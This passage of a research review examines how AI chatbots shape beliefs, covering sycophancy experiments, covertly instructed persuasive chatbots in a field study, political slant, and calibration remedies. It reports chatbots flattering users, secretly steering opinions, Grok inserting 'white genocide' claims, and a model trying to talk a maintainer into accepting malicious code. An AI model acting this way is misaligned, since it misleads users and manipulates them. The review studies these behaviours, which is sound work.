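Here h is any hypothesis, d₀ is the evidence users started with, and d₁ is the chatbot's example. The left-hand side is how probable h seems after the chatbot replies, averaged over all users, and the right-hand side is how probable it seemed before. The two are equal because users mention each hypothesis in proportion to how plausible they find it. The chatbot's examples therefore turn up exactly as often as users expected, so they can't shift the average belief.

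The group as a whole learns nothing, but each user who keeps testing the same idea becomes surer of it, because they keep seeing examples that fit it. With unbiased examples, the same reasoning would eventually lead users to the truth, provided it was among the hypotheses they were considering.

#### A test with number sequences

To test the account, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind the sequence. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but people can easily guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". People told a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The chatbot then showed them another sequence. Each person made three guesses.

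| How the chatbot chose its sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 has no reason to doubt the guess, but seeing 2-8-14 would make her reconsider it. The ordinary chatbot behaved like the one told to confirm people's guesses. Its users became more confident, although about 94% of them failed to find the rule.

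Another chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. This was a higher share than with the ordinary chatbot, but the difference could easily be due to chance. As in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, selecting evidence seems to do more harm than giving compliments.

The results support the prediction about confidence better than the one about discovery. People whose guesses the chatbot contradicted did not find the rule significantly more often than people whose guesses it confirmed. The fall of 56.8 points is also uncertain, because 16% of people who saw random sequences gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. A chatbot that offers 8-10-12 to someone who has just said "goes up by two" may also be continuing a pattern, as chatbots ordinarily do, rather than flattering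 the user. The user is misled in either case, but if the chatbot is only continuing a pattern, reducing its flattery might not solve the problem.

### Can people allow for flattery?

The woman reached 89% because she didn't know how readily the chatbot agreed. People who do know can discount its agreement, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found signs that they do.

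The 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much money to give a stranger, how to invest, or how far to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. They first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions without any advice and others after spending about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident about their leaning.

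The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Even so, it narrowed the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 SD compared with no chat. The researchers surveyed 249 experts, and 82% predicted that the chatbot would widen this gap. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap narrowed less and was not detectably different from the gap without a chat.

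Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the chatbot and roughly allowed for its bias. In tasks with correct answers, the ordinary chatbot made people 0.12 SD more accurate. The gap also narrowed more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts.

A sycophantic adviser can still be useful. Suppose a chatbot agrees with 90% of good ideas and 60% of bad ones. Its agreement should multiply the odds that an idea is good by 1.5 (90 ÷ 60), so a user who thought the idea had a 50% chance of being good should raise that to 60%. Its disagreement should divide the odds by 4 (40 ÷ 10), so she should lower her estimate from 50% to 20%. A user who knows these rates will give little weight to praise and take an objection very seriously. She will be misled only if the chatbot is more sycophantic than she realises.

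That would explain why extra sycophancy made the advice less useful, since the participants couldn't know that the researchers had changed the chatbot. It also fits the finding that the gap narrowed more among people who use AI at least weekly, who may have learned how much to discount. But frequent users probably differ from other people in many ways, and the participants who called Cheng and colleagues' approving chatbot "objective" were evidently not discounting much.

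The two sets of experiments also used different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, so they can't show whether people would have been better off with no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann did compare advice with no advice, but few of their thirty decisions resemble a political argument or a quarrel with a friend. People probably want to get a budget decision right, but when they describe a quarrel they may mainly want support. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments on political issues, where people often have a side to defend, the ordinary chatbots had no clear effect in either direction.

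Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones, but Conlon and Schwardmann's found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results could be right if people like agreement better than contradiction but don't want ever more of it. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. This counts against the common prediction that competition for users will make chatbots steadily more flattering, although companies could still change course.

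### Slant that comes from instructions

A chatbot can be slanted regardless of its user's views. *Just a few chats with a biased AI* (Petrova, 2025) describes an experiment by Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington and her colleagues, who randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. To create the slant, the researchers secretly added a line such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" to everything the participant typed. The line set a viewpoint but didn't instruct the chatbot to change anyone's mind.

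In the first task, people gave their opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriages, which are harder to end than ordinary ones. They then talked to a chatbot to learn more and gave their opinions again. Compared with people who had the neutral chatbot, those who had a slanted one moved towards its side, even when that side was the other party's. Democrats became more supportive of conservative positions after talking to the conservative chatbot. Republicans showed the same pattern, though less strongly on topics conservatives usually support, perhaps because their support was already high.

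In the second task, people acted as a city's mayor and divided a budget among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They discussed their plan with the chatbot and then made a final version. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education and gave more to public safety and veterans. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot gave more to education and welfare and less to public safety.

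The conservative chatbot emphasised security and protecting citizens, while the liberal one emphasised fairness and supporting vulnerable people. The slanted chatbots did not use persuasive techniques, such as appeals to authority, more often than the neutral one.

In Fisher's study, about half of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised the slant when asked afterward, and their opinions had shifted as much as those of people who hadn't noticed it. Warnings about bias did weaken persuasion in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, perhaps because people received them before the conversation. Some of Fisher's participants may have recognised the slant only when asked about it.

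This experiment shows that a chatbot with hidden instructions can move people towards the other party's positions. It doesn't show how much ordinary chatbots influence people, because few commercial chatbots answer as radicals of either party. The 299 participants also came from two parties and each used one of three chatbots, so each group had only about 50 people, too few for a precise estimate.

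### Slant that comes from training

Models can also pick up a slant from their initial training text and from later training. Most larger models lean slightly left on average, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026).

Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and two colleagues tested this with 1,912 Americans, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*. Participants read short accounts of two little-known events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests for better academic representation of ethnic minorities. Some read the Wikipedia entries, while others read GPT-4o summaries written in response to a neutral request or with instructions to take a liberal or conservative slant. All the summaries were factually accurate and differed only in framing, tone and emphasis.

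Afterward, people gave their views on labour strikes and on using school curricula to advance social justice. Their answers were scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 among people who had read Wikipedia and 3.57 among those who had read the summaries requested with a neutral prompt. This difference, which is the effect of the slant from training, equals 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, about the same as the effect of Rathje and colleagues' agreeable chatbot.

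The instructed slants had less even effects. The liberal summaries made liberals, moderates and conservatives more liberal, while the conservative ones mainly affected people already conservative. Fisher's conservative chatbot did shift Democrats' views, possibly because they could discuss their plans with it, whereas Shu and Karell's participants only read a text.

The experiment compares GPT-4o with Wikipedia, so it shows that GPT-4o's accounts had a more liberal effect than Wikipedia's, but not how far either is from neutral. Both events were protests by workers or students. A model that describes protesters sympathetically would look liberal in this experiment but might look conservative if the event were a tax revolt. Karell told Dolan that better-known events would probably have produced no effect, and that it is unknown whether such small effects add up over many uses of a chatbot.

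### Do chatbots pull people towards the centre?

Some evidence seems to point the other way. In March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch reported in the *Financial Times* article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* that all the most widely used chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions. On average, Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left, so any of them would move a hardline conservative towards the centre. Burn-Murdoch reported that this was still true when the chatbots had information about the user's politics.

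James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that the users in this analysis were language models, not people. Burn-Murdoch gave half of them opinions taken from survey data and had them discuss political questions with the chatbots. He then calculated each user's new position as a weighted average of the original opinion (80%) and the chatbot's answer (20%).

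Consider a simulated user at 90 on a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right) who gets an answer at 55:

(0.8 × 90) + (0.2 × 55) = 83

The formula moves the user 7 points towards the centre. Any answer less extreme than the user's opinion would have had a similar effect, whether or not a real person would have found it convincing. The analysis is therefore evidence that chatbots' answers are more moderate than the opinions of people at the extremes, but not that those people would change their minds.

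Rosen-Birch objects that the *Science* persuasion study, which Burn-Murdoch cited to support his method, doesn't justify the 20% weight. He is right that the chatbots in that study had instructions to persuade, so their effects are a poor guide to ordinary conversations. His accusation that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy is less fair, because Burn-Murdoch reports that the result held after accounting for it.

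*AI Pandering* (2026) used a similar method and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Language models played users with various political views and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, revealing those views without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, and moved most when that view was extreme. They recommended different news sources to different users and varied in how confidently they stated the same facts. Researchers at Penn State also found that models mirrored people's political views more when they could correctly infer those views from the conversation.

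Like the *Financial Times* analysis, *AI Pandering* measured chatbots' answers, not changes in people's opinions. The two sets of results are compatible because an answer can move towards a user's opinion and still be more moderate than it. For example, on a scale from 0 to 100, a chatbot's answer might be at 45 when it has no information about the user, and at 65 once it has inferred that she is at 95. The answer has moved 20 points towards her but is still 30 points closer to the centre than her own opinion.

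Whether she then moves towards 65 depends on what the answer contains. If it includes facts she hadn't considered, some of them against her view, she may become more moderate, as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did. If it gives her only new facts that support her view, she may become more extreme, even though the chatbot's stated position is milder than hers, as happened when Rathje and colleagues' agreeable chatbots supplied facts. Measuring where an answer falls between left and right doesn't distinguish these two cases.

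## Do these effects appear when people use chatbots in ordinary life?

A politically slanted chatbot can influence people only if they bring up topics on which it is slanted. Someone who never asks about land taxes, for example, will never read its one-sided account of their history. Researchers can measure how much this limits a chatbot's influence with a field experiment, but not with a survey experiment.

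### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Velez and colleagues ran one between June and October 2026. They emailed nearly 5 million registered voters, most of them in California, and offered them a chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, voice and a phone app. People could even bring over their preferences from the chatbot they already used. For four weeks they got to know it through small tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks:

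- The covert group (1,422 people) had a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue briefly against their view on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- The open group (632 people) used the ordinary chatbot. In the final survey, they had one conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view at length and made no attempt to hide it.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the ordinary chatbot, and in the final survey they chatted about autumn.

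A universal basic income is a regular payment from the government to everyone, with no conditions. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it, politicians of both parties have backed similar ideas, and it fits into conversations about jobs and money. People earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, but they picked the subjects themselves.

| Effect on views about basic income, with 95% interval | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
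|---|---|---|
| Average of three questions (SD) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for paying every adult $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

The open conversation moved opinions about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert arguments. The covert effect is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned in advance, and its true size could be close to zero. They also asked one of the three questions every week and detected no effect in any week, and no sign of one building up.

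### Why the covert arguments did so little

A message has to reach someone before it can persuade them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments measure acceptance among people who are certain to receive the message. In the field experiment, the covert chatbot had trouble both reaching people and persuading them.

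After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then gave people in every group a news story about the economy and a list of suggested topics, which nearly doubled that share. Even so, 40% of the covert group never saw the chatbot mention the subject. People in this group had about 65 conversations on average, and the chatbot argued its side in just over one of them.

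To estimate the effect on people who did receive an argument, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the rise in exposure. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instructions raised the share who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The calculation assumes that the instructions had no effect on people who didn't hear such an argument. The result is still a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so accounting for low exposure reduces the tenfold difference to about fivefold.

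Some of the remaining difference is probably due to the effect fading over time. The open group answered minutes after their conversation, but someone in the covert group might have read the chatbot's last remark about basic income weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect after the same correction was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. These people were not a random subset, and the estimate is imprecise.

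The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small. It would have shown how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. In the *Science* study of persuasion, about 36% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect would have shrunk from 0.36 SD to 0.13 SD, about four times the covert effect instead of ten. The tenfold figure is therefore a fair comparison of what the two kinds of study measure, but it overstates the difference in lasting opinion change.

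The covert arguments were also short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. A passing remark is too short to contain the many facts that make chatbots persuasive in survey experiments.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether people who heard the argument more often changed their opinions more. They used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings that person would give the chatbot to make the argument. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further than those of the other group. This is only weak evidence against an effect of repetition, because if every persuasive conversation had the same effect, one extra conversation would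 have added only about 0.03 SD, which is too little for the experiment to detect or rule out.

An earlier test on the same platform showed that the hidden instructions could change opinions when the topic came up. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after nine weeks, when it was no longer detectable.

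#### What users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to say that the chatbot felt biased (0.12 SD) and seemed to be trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or to recommend it to a friend (0.11 SD for each). Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that secretly steered its users would risk losing some of them, and that stronger steering would be easier to detect. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other subjects, and the *New York Times* ran a column about it that month.

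The commercial penalty in the experiment was small, though. People in the covert group trusted the chatbot as much as everyone else did and sent about as many messages. They were paid to use it, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they would have stopped using a commercial product. A company that cared enough about a political outcome might accept a loss of this size.

#### Does the experiment overstate or understate the danger?

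The experiment made persuasion easier than it would usually be. Opinions on basic income are easy to move. Paying people and suggesting topics also led to more conversations, with more openings for persuasion, than there would otherwise have been. Velez and colleagues would expect an even smaller effect on opinions about abortion or immigration. Abortion also featured in only 0.04% of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 4.5% for everyday money and work.

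Other features of the study may have reduced the effect. The hidden instructions told the models to be restrained, and nobody had trained the models to be more persuasive. People had used the chatbot for only about four weeks before the covert arguments began, and they knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. A chatbot that relied on slanted sources might also persuade people more than one that adds a sentence or two of argument.

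A company could also steer its users to the left or right in general, instead of on one policy. It would have many more opportunities to do this, since a chatbot can slant its answers about taxes, policing or history without changing the subject. The experiment doesn't test this, and the effects of slanted answers described earlier came from studies in which researchers told people what to read or discuss.

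### How often do people talk politics with chatbots?

In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) analysed the largest collection of conversations, 4.30 million from three public datasets. He counted anything to do with public power as political, including a complaint to a government agency or a question about how a benefit works. Most political requests were practical. People wanted information, a draft or help with a document far more often than they wanted to state an opinion.

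Three analyses cover Americans' use of Claude in 2026. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a post in the newsletter Free Systems, uses data Anthropic released for April and May. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations from a week in late September, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) covers the election in November.

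| Conversations | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zu: several chatbots, 2023–2025 | Anything to do with public power | 3.9% |
| *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*: April and May 2026 | Politics and public records | about 0.5% |
| Anthropic: late September 2026 | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| | Asking whom or what to vote for | about 0.01% |
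| Anthropic: Election Day 2026 | Politics, broadly defined | about 10% |
| | Elections or voting | more than 5% |

The shares differ mainly because they rest on different definitions. A question about school funding, for example, is political by the broadest definition but isn't about voting. None of the figures describes all chatbot users. Zu's datasets include conversations that people chose to share publicly and others from a site for comparing models. Claude's users may also differ from ChatGPT's.

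A small share of conversations can still involve a fair number of people. If people each have 65 conversations in eight weeks, as the covert group did, and 0.51% concern elections, that is about a third of an election conversation per person. Election questions probably come mostly from a smaller group who ask several, but the share of people who ask at least one, which the analyses don't report, must be well above 0.51%.

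Requests for a voting recommendation were much rarer, at 0.01%, which would be about 25 in Anthropic's September sample. In the spring data, 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. But a chatbot can influence a vote without recommending a candidate, through which facts it includes when someone asks where the candidates stand.

Politics makes up a larger share of conversations with Claude around elections, according to Anthropic. In eight states that held primaries in May, the share of conversations about politics rose by about a fifth compared with 22 states that voted later. The share about elections or voting was about ten times as high on Election Day as in late September. People were also much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh their options or decide how to vote in less prominent contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures, than in prominent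 ones.

Zu found that after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential race for Donald Trump, Americans did not bring up politics much more often, but when they did discuss it, they voiced more opinions, used more emotional language and took more extreme positions. Conversations in other countries didn't show these changes. This matters for sycophancy because a chatbot can side with a user only if the conversation reveals the user's views.

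NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He first told it that he usually votes Republican but not for candidates from Trump's movement. ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. On immigration, it gave him more information about the sitting senator than about her challenger, who had published less on the subject. He thought of ChatGPT as a "people pleaser", so he had some idea of which answers to discount.

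### Getting voters to start a conversation

Unlike a company that owns a popular chatbot, a political campaign first has to get people's attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues measured how hard that is by running advertisements on Meta's platforms for a conversation with a chatbot. In one version, they offered $1 to anyone who took part. The advertisement reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them, or less than 1%, sent the chatbot at least two messages.

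From such trials, the researchers estimated that chatbots could persuade voters for $48 to $74 each, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertising. But they assumed that a chatbot would have its full survey effect on people who responded to an advertisement, while a video would have only 1% of its survey effect in real life. The 12 academics and campaign practitioners they had asked about the video gave a median estimate of 14%.

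The $100 comes from a price of 5 cents per viewing and an effect of 0.05 percentage points. Replacing 1% with 14% gives an effect of 0.7 points:

$0.05 ÷ 0.007 ≈ $7 per persuaded voter

By that estimate, advertising is far cheaper than a chatbot. Chen and colleagues reasonably chose 1% because campaigns often have very little effect in practice and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. Giving the chatbot no reduction is harder to justify, and they acknowledge that they may have overstated its effect.

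Campaigns tried chatbots in the 2026 midterms too. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign using them to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of the people it targeted. Suppose it had texted 100,000 people and each of the 1,700 who replied had a full conversation. If the effect on their votes was about 1.5 percentage points, roughly half the gap between opposing chatbots in the 2024 US election experiment, the campaign would have gained about 25 votes.

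### The dispute over real influence

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts the laboratory results but argues that getting people's attention and changing views they already hold are both harder than persuading them in a set conversation. Tadepalli goes further and says that persuasion in studies doesn't translate to the real world.

The reply rate is his best evidence. He also points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, about 90% of it by Republicans, and that the polls then underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If the advertisements had changed minds, he argues, Republicans should have beaten their polls. But advertisements provide little evidence about the effects of conversations, and an effect of a few tenths of a point would be undetectable given a four-point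 polling error.

Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations in it scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far campaigns spread. This too is evidence about posts that nobody read, not about conversations. The report also could cover only the operations that OpenAI caught. The field experiment supports his conclusion better than either example because it had a control group.

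Velez and colleagues themselves warn that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Suppose that a fifth of voters use the same chatbot, its owner secretly wants a ballot measure to pass, and half of those users oppose the measure. If the chatbot changes the votes of 1% of these opponents, it changes 0.1% of all votes:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.001

In a state where 10 million people vote, that is 10,000 votes, enough to decide only a very close contest. The 1-point effect is also too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

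People who think small effects matter can also point to the growth in use. About half of American adults say they use chatbots, according to NPR, and Anthropic reports that more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier US election. In the weeks before the 2024 vote, election-related activity reached just over 1% of the use of all Anthropic's products, according to *Elections and AI in 2024*, but that total included use by other companies' software, so the 2024 and 2026 figures can't be compared directly.

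*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* draws a parallel with Facebook, whose executives used to point out that political content made up only about 6% of what people saw. Many critics thought that a small share of so much activity could still shape elections. The parallel shows that a low share doesn't rule out harm, but it isn't evidence that chatbots have an effect.

The two sides also disagree about who asks chatbots about politics. Velez and colleagues expect those who ask to be the most politically engaged people, whose opinions are hardest to change. That is plausible for a presidential race, but much less so for a judicial race or an obscure ballot measure, where even a keen voter may have no opinion. Claude's users most often wanted help deciding in these lesser-known contests, and survey experiments have also found large effects on ballot measures. If chatbots are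 already influencing votes, they are most likely doing so in these contests, but none of these analyses measured how people voted after asking.

#### Does trust build over time?

Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them and form something like a relationship with them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who talked with a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot had a summary of their earlier conversations; for another, a profile based on a questionnaire; and for a third, no personal information.

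In all three groups, people found the chatbot more competent and useful with each session, felt closer to it, and reported taking more of its advice. Ratings of competence, usefulness and closeness rose about as fast whether or not the chatbot had personal information. After the first session, people with personalised chatbots were less inclined to take their advice than the others were, perhaps because the chatbots seemed intrusive. So repeated use seems to matter more than personalisation, which fits the finding that personal data adds little to political persuasion.

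The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so some of the rise may come from answering the same questions every day. Trust in advice about a friendship also may not carry over to politics. In the field experiment, trust in the chatbot rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 during the four weeks before the covert arguments began. The arguments had a larger effect on people who trusted it than on people who didn't (0.060 SD against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Longer use may make chatbots more persuasive, but eight weeks of use produced no visible increase.

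#### Influence on particular people

The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of AI being misused outside elections. In these reports, state-linked groups used AI to create false identities and get hired by Western companies, and extremist groups used it to expand recruitment. In one of the institute's own tests, a model tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code, an example of social engineering, which means manipulating people to get around security. The institute acknowledges that such cases don't show how effective AI is at influencing people.

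Low exposure is less of an obstacle to fraud, because a campaign needs thousands of conversations to win a few votes, while a fraudster may need to convince only one employer of a false identity. The field experiment is good evidence about secretly steering a large population through chatbots, but it provides much less evidence about persuading a chosen target.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, from the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) thinks that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals in the real world, but that people know less about its persuasive abilities than about its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI could soon surpass the best human persuaders, and that this would be among the most important dangers of AI. Linch's definition of persuasion also includes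 deception and building relationships, which a short chat about a policy hardly tests.

### Perceived understanding in ordinary use

Rafael Batista, who ran the number-sequence experiment with Griffiths, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that supports what a voter already thinks, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." That is a reasonable prediction from his experiment, but none of these studies of everyday use has tested it.

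The field experiment came closest to measuring perceived understanding, but did not quite do so. In the final survey, Velez and colleagues asked people whether they had learned something from using the chatbot, and the survey did not test what they had learned. Akbulut and colleagues asked how competent the chatbot seemed, not how well people understood the subjects they discussed with it. Records of conversations contain no such ratings.

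A good study would have tested both voters who worked through their ballots with a chatbot in November and voters who used the official guide.

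## What keeps opinions and confidence in line with the evidence?

Suppose a voter reads ten claims from a chatbot about a ballot measure. Eight are true, and she believes all ten, so she is right about eight. If a warning makes her reject half of them at random, the chatbot persuades her half as much, but she is now right about only five: the four true claims she accepts and the one false claim she rejects. If only two of the ten claims had been true, the same warning would have raised the number she was right about from two to five.

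A remedy that only makes people harder to persuade helps when a chatbot is inaccurate but does harm when it is accurate. In the *Science* study of persuasion, roughly eight in ten claims were accurate. A better remedy improves calibration, so that people believe true claims more than false ones and feel they understand a subject only as well as they can explain it. Few experiments have measured this directly.

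### Chatbots that leave some of the thinking to the user

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, interviewed 16 students about what would make them think harder when using AI, then built a chatbot called Deep3. They randomly assigned 85 other people, nearly all current students, to a standard chatbot or to one of Deep3's three modes:

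- *Future-self explanations.* The chatbot answers a question, asks the user to explain the answer back in their own words, and corrects any misunderstanding. One of the students interviewed had wanted something like talking to "myself that knows a lot more".
- *Contrastive learning.* The chatbot adds counterarguments, tempting wrong answers and questions about the difference between them. The user can ignore these.
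- *Guided hints.* The chatbot breaks the problem into steps and doesn't give the final answer unless the user presses a button for it after trying.

Participants had 6 to 8 minutes to learn an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes to solve a logic puzzle about coins and a balance scale. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded.

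People with the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 on average, but scored only 1.90 out of 3. In the future-self group, the average rating was 4.32 and the average score 2.36. Putting both on a scale from 0% to 100% makes them easier to compare:

standard chatbot: (4.65 − 1) ÷ 4 ≈ 91% understanding claimed, 1.90 ÷ 3 ≈ 63% shown

future-self explanations: (4.32 − 1) ÷ 4 = 83% claimed, 2.36 ÷ 3 ≈ 79% shown

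The gap between rated understanding and test scores is 28 points with the standard chatbot and 4 points with future-self explanations. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from higher scores and the rest from lower ratings. Converting ratings to percentages is rough, since someone who rates their understanding at 4 isn't predicting a score of 75%. Eleftheriou and colleagues describe the future-self group as the best calibrated but don't report a statistical test of calibration, and the difference in scores on the concept could be chance. These participants had also just practised explaining the concept, which is good preparation for a test that asks for an explanation.

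Guided hints led to the most learning. On the puzzle, the group given hints scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than the group using the standard chatbot, which averaged 1.40 out of 4. This was the only clear difference in scores between any mode and the standard chatbot. Each group had only about 21 people, so the true effect is probably smaller. The three modes also gave shorter answers than the standard chatbot and offered quizzes and summaries, so the hints may not explain the whole difference.

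It is hard to judge how much extra effort these chatbots require. Overall ratings of workload didn't differ clearly between the groups. According to the paper's text, the future-self group learned the concept faster than the standard group, but the paper's statistics seem to show that they took longer. People in the contrastive group reported the most mental demand and the least frustration, perhaps because they skipped much of the work. The chatbot set them about 2.5 quizzes per task, and they answered 0.8 on average. Some people in the future-self group weren't sure whether they had to respond when the chatbot asked them to explain. Outside a study, students who find these chatbots tiresome can go back to ChatGPT.

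#### Feedback on one's own use of AI

Another approach leaves the chatbot unchanged and shows people how they are using it. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 adults in the UK practised fractions and then took a test without help. During practice, most could use a chatbot that gave a complete answer only if asked. After each exercise, some received a short comment on how much of the work they had handed to the chatbot and what that meant for their own practice. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help.

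| Maier and colleagues: what people had during practice | Exercises on which they asked for the complete answer | Score on the test without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Chatbot | 18% | 62% |
| Chatbot and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Chatbot and points for using less help | 15% | 58% |
| Chatbot, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

The two groups with feedback averaged about 66% on the test, while the other two chatbot groups averaged 60%. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, and the feedback only brought people level with those who had practised without AI. The points made people use the chatbot less but didn't help them learn.

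People predicted their scores before the test. Those who had received feedback predicted no more accurately than the others, and their confidence was no better a guide to which of their answers were right. The feedback seems to have improved people's skill but not their judgement of it.

#### Helping people judge an answer

Calibration also matters when people only need to know whether to believe an answer. A small experiment by Palod and colleagues suggests that showing arguments for and against an answer reduces misplaced trust. An earlier study by Kim and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues review, found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

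Other remedies only make people more sceptical. According to the same review, Bo and colleagues tested several ways of reducing reliance on AI advice. These curbed excessive reliance but didn't make people better at telling when to rely on the advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) adds that some remedies backfire or leave people relying on AI too little.

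### Warnings

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning of a few sentences in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may have motives beyond informing people, may emphasise one side of an issue, and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate."

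Everyone then talked to a chatbot instructed to change their opinion. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. People who had seen the warning changed their opinions 48% less than those who hadn't (plausible range 37% to 59%). Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this gave them no detectable extra protection.

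The reduction looks smaller when measured in points. Without a warning, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points out of 100, and the warning cut this by about 2.1 points, which would be a quarter rather than a half. This comparison is rough because the two averages weight the two experiments differently, but it suggests that the warning removed a smaller share of the effect where the chatbot was most persuasive. Some of the 8.4 points may also be ordinary drift towards the middle of the scale, since there was no neutral conversation for comparison.

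Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the warning also made people resist accurate arguments, and leave that question to future research. They find it hopeful that people's general trust in AI didn't detectably fall. But someone can still trust AI in general and dismiss a good argument from a particular chatbot. The warning's effect also didn't vary detectably across conversations, including between those that relied on facts and those that relied on emotion. If people had been using the warning to pick out weak arguments, we might expect a larger effect in the emotional conversations.

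#### Distrust of a chatbot that is right

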